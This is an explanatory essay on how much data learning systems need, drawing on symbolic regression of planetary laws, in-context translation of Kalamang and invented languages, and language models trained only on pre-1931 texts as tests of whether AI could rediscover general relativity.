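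However, Lemos and colleagues had built much of Newton's physics into the program. It assumed his second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (every force has an equal and opposite one). It also gave each body a single adjustable number for its mass, and treated all places and directions in space alike. The program still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. They acknowledge these assumptions and argue that no one can discover a theory without some like them.

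A learner with even stronger assumptions needs even less data. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that found Kepler's third law from 13 bodies orbiting the Sun. Given the time T of one orbit and the size a of the orbit for each body, or 26 numbers, it found that T²/a³ is the same for all of them. If a learner already assumes that T is proportional to some power of a, two planets are enough. Jupiter's orbit is 5.20 times the size of the Earth's and takes 11.86 years, so the power is log 11.86 / log 5.20 = 1.50, which matches Kepler's law.

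From there it is a short step to Newton. By his laws of motion, a planet of mass m in a circular orbit of radius R needs a force of

F = 4π²mR / T².

Kepler's third law gives T² = 4π²R³/(GM), where M is the mass of the star. Substituting this into the formula for the force leaves

F = GMm / R².

In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) had a program follow this route with data on the Solar System, planets of other stars and double stars. They had calculated the forces in advance from Newton's second law, and they acknowledge that their program works within Newton's concepts and could not have invented them.

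So the law of gravity can follow from 26 numbers, but producing those numbers took a great deal of work. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), Kepler found his third law by searching through thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes how a program recovered the shape of Mars's orbit from 180 positions in Kepler's own tables, with some help narrowing the search. But those tables give the position of Mars as seen from the Sun, so someone had already decided to use the Sun as the viewpoint and converted the sightings from Earth.

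Choosing the variables matters just as much. In *Flexible Bayesian Nonlinear Model Configuration* (2020), a standard formula search found nothing meaningful when given 223 observations and all ten candidate variables. The paper's own method found Kepler's third law, and did so more reliably with more computation. Computation can therefore replace some human guidance, at least when the right variables are already on the list.

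### Changing what the transformer assumes

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even in basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made some progress in *From Kepler to Newton* with three changes to the transformer.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network represents space. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours. Even after 20 billion tokens, its map was so blurred that a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Liu's group estimated from a simpler problem that doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions were close together from the start.

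This let small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to recover from these errors.

With these two changes the network predicted orbits well, but it still did not work like Newton. When it could use the last 100 positions, the researchers could recover the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from a simple weighted sum of its internal activity, but they could recover the force less well. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

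The last change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions. Two points are not enough to determine an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

This is the second difference from the falling apple, rearranged to predict the third frame from the first two. To use it, the network has to work out the acceleration at the planet's current position, which for a given planet amounts to working out the force. Liu and colleagues could now read the force from the network with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be an exact match), up from about 0.9 when the network used 100 positions.

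The researchers describe their three assumptions as minimal. Using ordinary numbers for positions is certainly a modest assumption, but the limit of two positions is a much bigger hint. They chose two because they knew that Newton's equation relates three successive positions, and a learner that did not know the answer would have no obvious reason to make that choice. Their simulations were also simpler than Vafa's, with one planet and a star whose pull never varied, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. The network did not write down a law, and the researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

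Even so, both experiments make it hard to believe that data alone leads to the general law. Vafa's network trained on 20 billion tokens without finding it, while the formula programs found it from a tiny fraction of that data because people had already supplied most of the physics. This counts against the blank-start reading, in which people supply no prior knowledge.

A superintelligence could try many sets of assumptions by itself and keep the best, but it would need a good way to judge them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network that used 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that used two, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out the noise. A learner that chose between the networks by their prediction error on familiar orbits would therefore have picked the one that learned Kepler's ellipses over the one that learned Newton's force.

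## Learning a new language from a prompt

Vafa's orbit network began with random parameters, but a pretrained language model can apply what it learned from trillions of words to each new problem. An unfamiliar language is a good test of how much that helps, because the model has to learn new words and rules but already has a general idea of what a language is.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

Interest in in-context learning goes back to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Before then, a developer who wanted a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative would usually collect thousands of labelled reviews and train the model further on them. With GPT-3, it was often enough to put a few labelled reviews in the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one for the model to label. Each solved example is called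 a "shot", so this method is called few-shot prompting.

OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. But ordinary text is full of lists, tables and exercises with answers, and a model predicts these better if it can pick up the pattern from the first few entries. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues called this an implicit form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

### How ten examples can be enough

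The leading explanation of few-shot prompting is that the model behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference, as Xie and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, such as a recipe or a biography. In the same way, it can infer from several solved examples in a row which task comes next. Xie's group proved that in-context learning appears when the training text is a mixture of simple random processes, each with hidden states that determine which words appear. Li and Teng's result about Bayesian mixtures belongs to the same line of work.

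Suppose pretraining has prepared a model for 1,024 tasks and makes them equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's weight by the probability that the task gives to the example, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If each example rules out half of the remaining tasks, only one is left after ten examples. But if pretraining gave the true task zero weight, its weight stays at zero no matter how many examples the model sees. The model will settle on whichever wrong task fits the examples best, and further examples may make it more confident in the wrong answer.

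It is slightly optimistic to assume that each example rules out exactly half of the remaining tasks. If each wrong task has an independent 50% chance of fitting any example, about one wrong task remains on average after ten examples. It takes 17 examples to bring the expected number of wrong tasks remaining below 0.01.

Many tasks differ by degree, so a model can't just cross them off a list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through a case of this kind. In its simplest form, the task is to find the slope w of a line y = wx from noisy points, when the prior expects slopes near zero. The best estimate is

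w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ),

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. Let λ be 1, and let every example have x = 1 and y = 2. One example gives an estimate of 1, halfway between the prior and the data, while nine examples give 1.8. A model with a well-chosen prior needs fewer points to get close.

Small transformers learn to behave like this. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes one trained on 12.8 million artificial prompts. The slopes implied by its predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the process "amortized" inference, because pretraining does the heavy computation once and the model reuses the result for every prompt. The network doesn't store an explicit list of tasks and apply Bayes' rule to it.

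The account describes large language models less accurately. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared a model's probability estimates after seeing medical data in its prompt with those that Bayes' rule would produce from the same starting estimates. The two agreed on a diabetes dataset but disagreed on one about heart disease. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also points out that much of the theory covers only new tasks drawn from the same mixture as the training tasks.

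When researchers put examples with random answers in the prompt, such as "negative" beside a glowing review, models did almost as well on the next item as they did with correct ones. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) takes this as evidence that examples mostly help the model identify a task it already knows, and teach it little.

In-context learning can still produce something new, because a prior doesn't have to list every task separately. A model trained on many grammar books and phrase books may have learned a general procedure for translating with reference material, which it could then apply to a new language. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier has even produced simple Python programs from examples. Researchers can test whether the translation procedure works on a real language.

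### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The linguist Eline Visser wrote a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, used the grammar to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model gets the grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

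The usual score is chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 result as 45.8 for translation into Kalamang. A linguist who had never learned the language scored 57.0 on the same task with the same materials.

The models of 2023 couldn't fit the whole grammar into a prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, could process a million tokens at once, and it scored 59.1 with the entire book in its prompt. Shaw's group got almost the same score when they repeated the test, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 in their experiments.

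Shaw and colleagues describe Gemini's score as better than the linguist's, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that the models of 2023 and 2024 fell short. The scores differ by only 2.1 chrF points, and Shaw's group put the standard deviation of their own Kalamang scores at about 3, so it is fairest to call the result a tie.

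The model also tied with only one person. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) object in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the human may have learned from some of them while taking the test. In the Gemini evaluation, a similarly non-fluent learner also rated both the model's translations and their own.

### Example sentences against explanations

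A grammar book explains how a language works and gives example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, on each. They used chrF++, a version of the score that also accounts for word order, so their figures can't be compared with those above.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
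|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples looked up for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's examples alone gave 85% of the whole book's improvement in translation into Kalamang, and all of its improvement in translation into English. Aycock's group could predict the scores from how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt, and found that the book's explanations had no significant benefit beyond the extra vocabulary they contained.

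The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, but a bare word list did better at a ninth of the length. In the last row, 800 words of well-chosen examples beat the whole book for translation into Kalamang. The book was still necessary, because a search program had to pick those examples out of it for each test sentence. Meta reports a similar pattern for its Llama 4 Maverick model, which had a chrF of 54.0 into Kalamang with half the book in the prompt and 50.8 with all of it.

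Shaw's group ran a harder test with Kanuri, a language with almost ten million speakers in and around Nigeria but little text online. They scanned a 373-page grammar that had never been digitised and asked native speakers to translate 2,000 new sentences, many of them long and complicated. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 on everyday vocabulary when it had the book's example sentences and a dictionary. A linguist with the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3, so the model again matched a person, but both translated poorly. Native speakers translated the results back into English, and an English speaker compared them with the original sentences. GPT-4.1's version was judged closer to the original than a native speaker's in about 14% of comparisons, and the linguist's in about 13%, where 50% would mean equal quality. One sentence that advised staying away from people who shout in public came back as advice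 about people who investigate where meetings are being held.

The high Kalamang scores therefore owe a good deal to simple test sentences that resemble the ones in the book.

### Invented languages and olympiad puzzles

Visser's grammar is free to download, so newer models may have trained on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, avoided this problem by inventing a language, Camlang, with its own grammar book and dictionary. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 98% of a set of common-sense questions correctly in English but only 47% when they were translated into Camlang. The weakest model got 21% in Camlang, about the same as guessing among five options. A human who had learned the language from the same two books got 87%. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that most correct answers came from matching individual words with the dictionary. GPT-5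 followed some of the grammar, but often incompletely. These results are preliminary and include only one human for comparison, but the difference is large.

Petty and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could translate between pairs of generated artificial languages when given their complete rules but no example translations. They counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with small grammars and short sentences, which shows that a model can learn from rules without examples. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew to several thousand rules. A different word order in the target language barely affected accuracy, and one of the most common mistakes was choosing the wrong word from the right vocabulary. GPT-5 seems to have interpreted the rules correctly but lost track of them as their number grew. An ordinary parsing program could apply thousands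 of such rules without error, so a model that could write and run one might avoid the problem.

The same experiments cast doubt on scores like chrF, which measure how much a translation's text overlaps with a reference translation. Such scores made GPT-5's translations look much better than they were, and the Kalamang results depend on them.

Training can make a model better at using a reference book. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) had a small model with 4 billion parameters translate other rare languages with dictionary entries, sentences and grammar passages in the prompt, and rewarded it for high chrF. Its score for translating into Kalamang, which it had not trained on, rose from 26 to 35. Its average across five unfamiliar languages rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on correct translations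 instead lowered that average from 18 to 9, apparently because the model learned the training languages and got worse at using the prompt. With reinforcement learning, leaving out the grammar passages lowered the Kalamang score by only 1.5 points, while leaving out the sentences lowered it by 7 and leaving out the dictionary by 8.

The best recent result comes from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small set of examples. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models the problems from the 2026 contest, which drew 255 students from 46 countries. The official jury marked some of the answers by the same rules as the students' papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, since replaced by newer models, scored high enough for a gold medal. Two much smaller systems, each limited to one modest graphics chip and 30 minutes, scored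 in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

Olympiad problems are closer to the sparse-data premise than a grammar book is, because the solver has to discover the rules. For Kalamang, Visser had already worked out the grammar, divided the words into their parts and translated the sentences. But olympiad setters choose examples that contain enough information for a solution, whereas observations of the world aren't selected that way.

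### Whether pretraining counts

In the Kalamang experiments, the model was about as sample-efficient as the linguist if only the prompt counts, but far less so if pretraining counts as well. The two had the same book, and the model did about as well. Given half the book, Llama 4 Maverick came within three points of the linguist. However, *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives Maverick's training data as 22 trillion tokens, about 110,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for an adult.

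Some people think that only the data in the prompt should count when comparing a model's sample efficiency with a person's. A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a discussion of Patel's essay, calls in-context learning the direct equivalent of human learning and argues that it can teach a model a new programming language from a few samples. The commenter adds that adults can learn new mathematics because of what generations of mathematicians worked out, and that a cave dweller with the same brain would find it much harder. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern likewise lists learning a language from a book among the fair comparisons in which networks do about as well as people, but treats the enormous amount of data needed for pretraining as an unsolved puzzle.

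As the cave dweller example shows, people also rely on knowledge they didn't discover. But a modern adult got that knowledge through schooling and reading, which Patel's 200 million words already include. A fair comparison would count both the person's whole education and the model's pretraining.

The trained-mind reading takes earlier knowledge for granted, so for that reading only the data in the prompt should be counted. Measured this way, the evidence from languages is favourable. Current models can work out the rules of an olympiad puzzle from a small set of examples, as the best students do, and can roughly translate a simple sentence when given a few hundred well-chosen words. They are less good at mastering a complete language from its description, judging by GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

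Under the blank-start reading, all the data counts, including the 22 trillion tokens. Nothing in the Kalamang work suggests that a network with random parameters could learn to translate from the grammar book alone, because it would also have to learn English from that book. The limit reading doesn't depend on either count, because an ideal reasoner's prior doesn't come from training.

A company needs to pretrain a model only once, an advantage that a simple total of its training data doesn't show. Any number of copies can then learn different things from different prompts, whereas every human linguist has to grow up first. This reduces the amount of pretraining per task, but not the amount of data the first copy needed.

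### After the context ends

A model that learns Kalamang from a prompt keeps none of it once the prompt is gone, whereas a person who studies the language for a month will remember some of it a year later. Without the reference material, Šnajdr's model scored 17 on translation into Kalamang, not much better than the 15 it had scored before any training. The training had improved its ability to use a dictionary, but it still depended on the prompt for the Kalamang itself.

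The simplest remedy is to supply the book again every time, which uses more computation but no new data. Researchers have also tried to make the learning last, and have tested two methods on Kalamang. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces a long document with a smaller representation that the model can reuse, and *SIEVE* (2026) trains the content of a prompt into the model's parameters. Ordinary training can work too. Aycock's group spent an hour training a small translation model, which already knew about 200 languages, on roughly 1,200 sentences from the grammar. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost exactly the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole book in its prompt.

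A model can also write notes for itself, but the notes have to be useful. Epoch AI gave models the rulebook for the card game Earthborne Rangers, had them play up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. A person may need dozens of games to master it, and an expert scores about 20 out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which earned a gold-medal score in linguistics, all stayed far below that and barely improved from the first game to the last.

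## Models trained only on old texts and the relativity test

In the tests with unfamiliar languages, somebody already knew the answers. A harder test for a model is to find something that nobody has written down yet. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed testing this by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if this is possible, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

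The proposal bears directly on the trained-mind reading, because Einstein had very few puzzling observations to work with and a great deal of theory.

### What Einstein had to go on

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews the evidence of the time. Newton's theory of gravity was not in doubt. Experiments had shown that an object's inertial mass (how strongly it resists a push) equals its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun creeps forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had tried to explain this with an unseen planet called Vulcan.

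General relativity explains the anomaly without any adjustable number. It predicts that the closest point moves forward on each orbit by an extra

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the average of the planet's nearest and farthest distances, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree, which matches the observations. It was a triumph for the theory, but a two-digit number contains fewer than seven bits.

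The available theory was much richer. Einstein had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, his own special relativity of 1905, and a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed for its own sake. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Physicists could find this contradiction by reading, without making any new measurements.

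The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He realised in 1907 that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, published the principle that year, and developed it in another paper in 1911. The training text for a model with that cutoff could therefore include the principle, if it covered German physics journals.

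Much of the remaining work was mathematics. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake, then sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. By then the mathematician David Hilbert was competing with him to find the equations, which suggests that Einstein's principles had put them within reach of others.

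### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set a harder task by ending the training data at 1900, before special relativity. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model, Machina Mirabilis, on about 22 billion tokens. He described experimental results to it and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity in its answers.

One of these results was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but only bluer light gives each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets whose energy depends on its colour. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, reports that Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of packets, but it leaves out the link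 between energy and colour that explains the experiment.

Such moments were rare, and the model never built on them. Most of its answers imitated the physics prose of its period without following the reasoning. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects seem to fall as they do on Earth. The thought experiment supplied the central idea and left only its consequences to work out, but the model still didn't get to general relativity.

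These failures would be more informative if the model could do easier science. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions (they are unrelated to ARC-AGI-3), and in HellaSwag the model must choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

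| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Web, to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern, to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

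Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. The test is a little unfair because the questions are modern, but a system that scores this low wouldn't discover relativity, no matter how discovery works.

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff close to the one Hassabis proposed. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English text, most of it from the nineteenth century. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the text, and scientific papers only 0.13%. Even a much larger model trained on this collection would have trouble continuing Einstein's work, because he published in German.

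### Python from 1930

Talkie is the most capable of the three. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of old text from the effect of a small model.

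In their most striking test, Levine and colleagues asked models to write functions in Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. They tested pairs of historical and modern, web-trained models of increasing size. The historical models did far worse, though they improved slowly as they grew. The paper plots the success rates without listing them, on a scale that ends at about 25%, so even the modern models seem to have failed most of the problems.

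Every correct program from a historical model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but chance could also explain the result. The line contains only three plus or minus signs, so a program that copied it and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time and would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

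Still, a model trained on no computer programs wrote working code from a few examples, which slightly supports the trained-mind reading. Its training texts included algebra, ciphers and logic, and it evidently applied some of what it learned from them to an unfamiliar notation.

Talkie performs about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closes about half the gap. Much of the rest may come from bad transcription. Software transcribed the old pages from scans, and in controlled tests a model trained on such text learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

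Talkie has more knowledge of its own period than its twin. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and measured which answers each model gave the highest probability. Talkie gave the correct answer the highest probability on 44% of the knowledge and inference questions, against 34% for its twin. But when the models had to write their own answers, commercial models trained on modern text did better than any historical model. Talkie's main weakness is therefore not a lack of familiarity with the period.

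### How later knowledge gets in

A model can pass the relativity test without working out relativity if its training text contains anything written after the cutoff, a problem researchers call leakage. A scan of an 1880 book may include a 1960 introduction, a library may have recorded the wrong date, and a footnote may mention a later discovery. Levine's group trained a classifier to detect words and phrases that didn't belong to the period, and removed the documents it flagged. They still found that an early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the published version had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

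Modern influence can also enter during the later stages of training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, the group used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and after this training an early version wrote in the list format typical of modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing each answer it learned from to contain only words from a pre-1914 source passage and a short list of function words like "the".

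Researchers measure leakage mainly by testing how much later events surprise a model. They give it a one-sentence description of an event and calculate

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes),

with the loss in natural units. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens. If a model has read nothing after 1930, the figure should rise for later events. Talkie's does, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models became more surprised after their cutoffs, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, remained roughly level throughout.

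However, a rise in surprise doesn't prove that the training data excluded text from after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, tested on histories that later writers compiled. Surprise also rose for other models trained on older text, including one whose training data included one of the test histories. Later events may be harder to predict from the vocabulary and subjects of older writing.

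Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models about 1,744 events and had another AI judge whether they knew what happened and when. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leakage. This check would detect a model that knows about the United Nations, but it could easily miss the leaks that matter for the 1911 test. One stray sentence in the training data explaining that gravity is the curvature of space and time would reveal most of the answer, but would hardly affect an average over so many political events.

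Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is no substitute for training one only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly. Even if the model's answer never mentions curved space, later knowledge may still steer it toward the line of thought that will succeed.

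### Zahavy's case against the leap

Zahavy argues that language models of any size lack a kind of reasoning that Einstein needed, and that this is a bigger problem than the small size of the models trained on old texts. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation, which may be a new rule.

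Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was too little to learn from. Training changes a model to reduce its prediction errors, and in 1911 the predictions of Newton's theory were almost perfect. A learner that prefers short explanations would have the same difficulty, since adding an unseen planet to Newton's theory is at first simpler than adopting a new geometry. General relativity became elegant only after Einstein had spent years trying and abandoning equations.

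Deduction can't supply new axioms either, because it starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made an abductive leap by imagining physical experiences, such as standing in an accelerating elevator. A language model has only other people's words for such experiences. Zahavy suggests giving it a simulated world to act in, where it could cut the elevator's cable and find out what happens.

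He concedes more about the other steps. He thinks a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations, and Mercury's orbit from them, and might have caught the mistake of 1913. It might also notice by itself that Newton's gravity conflicts with Maxwell's theory. By his account, a model trained on texts up to 1911 could find the equivalence principle in them, although Einstein added some of his other assumptions only in 1912 and 1913.

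The weakest step is the claim that the leap requires physical experience. The mechanical part of Einstein's happiest thought takes two lines of algebra. Because the two kinds of mass are equal, every falling body satisfies

x″ = g,

where x is the distance fallen and x″ its acceleration. Now measure each position from an observer who started falling from rest at the same moment, so that ξ = x − gt²/2. Then

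ξ″ = 0,

and gravity has disappeared from the observer's surroundings. Einstein's bold step was to assume that this holds for all of physics, including light. Imagining the fall may have helped him to take this step, but a reasoner could also get there by asking whether a rule that holds for falling bodies might hold for everything else.

The data probably also gave a reason to look for a new theory. Suppose a theory allows the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass to be anything between 0 and 2. Finding it within one part in a billion of 1 is then a one-in-a-billion coincidence, so a theory that requires equality gains about 30 bits of evidence over one that leaves the ratio open. Newton's theory can avoid most of this penalty by stipulating that the masses are equal, but an unexplained stipulation like this is a clue. Training that only reduces prediction errors would not use the clue,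 but a trained model could find it by reasoning about the theory, as Einstein did.

Later results have weakened another part of Zahavy's argument. He cites the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction because the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. Language models have since reached the human level on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also have hidden rules. Zahavy could reply that these puzzles don't involve imagined physical experience, and that guessing the rules of a small grid is far easier than revising the concepts of space and time. He could also cite the network that learned to predict orbits without finding Newton's law. But that network had no prior knowledge of theory, so its failure is weak evidence about a model that has read physics.

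### New mathematics without new data

Mathematics offers better evidence of what frontier models can do with existing knowledge. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT researcher who worked on the orbit experiment, considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching through cases. Mullainathan adds that the disproof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and contained nothing like Einstein's leap.

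The model reached the result using only what was in its training or followed from it, with no new observations. Mathematicians had failed to find it for 80 years. This supports the trained-mind reading, since it shows that a mind that already knows a lot can work out much more by thinking.

Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, complains that every few months a headline credits AI with proving a theorem or solving a millennium problem (one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize), and people then predict that physics will be next. Mathematicians can check a proof without observing the world, but a theory of physics can be consistent and elegant and still be wrong, and only observation can settle whether it is. A superintelligence choosing between a thousand consistent theories of quantum gravity might still have to wait for the equipment to test them,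 even if it knew exactly which experiment to do.

General relativity is an unusually favourable case for pure thought. A candidate theory had to agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, conserve energy and account for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. Einstein could check all of this on paper with data that astronomers had already collected. Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight only in 1919, after Einstein had published the theory. Most questions about the world have fewer such checks, so success with relativity wouldn't show that pure thought works equally well for chemistry or for a particular person's intentions.

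Some evidence suggests that frontier models can already handle the mathematical side of such work. Anthropic (2026) reports that a model found a simple formula for a complicated amplitude, a quantity physicists use to calculate the probability of a particle interaction. Physicists had identified the problem, and the model simplified and generalised their expressions. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that physicists at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. The rest came from problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers, and correcting these raised scores from as low as 30% to as high as 94%.

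The models that have attempted the relativity test are far below this level. Talkie's score on school science is closer to that of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

### What a larger test could show

Nobody has given the 1911 test to a model of frontier ability, partly because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough for a model like GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model first, in the summer of 2026, but *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest historical models that September. By comparison, Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model trained only on text up to 1911 would therefore need much higher sample efficiency to match today's models in physics, or a way to gain ability without more historical text.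 Reinforcement learning on mathematics might provide one, since a computer can check the answers and the problems need not mention anything discovered after 1911.

If such a model did find general relativity, it would be strong evidence for the trained-mind reading, because the model would have gone from a large body of theory and a few bits of anomalous data to a correct account of gravity that almost nobody expected. The evidence would be weaker the more help the model had. Asking it for "a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity" would reveal which problem is worth solving, which Einstein had to decide for himself. If the model made a million attempts and physicists who know the right equations picked the best one, their choice could contribute up to 20 bits of information. The model should therefore have to choose its own best theory, which it could do by checking its candidates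 against Mercury's orbit.

Even if a model passed the test cleanly, the result would not support the claim that a system starting with no knowledge could learn the world from very little data. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 1,300 times as much language as the adult in Patel's comparison encounters, and those tokens include the conclusions of centuries of measurement. Einstein could work from so few anomalies because Newton, Maxwell and many others had already compressed a huge number of observations into a few equations.

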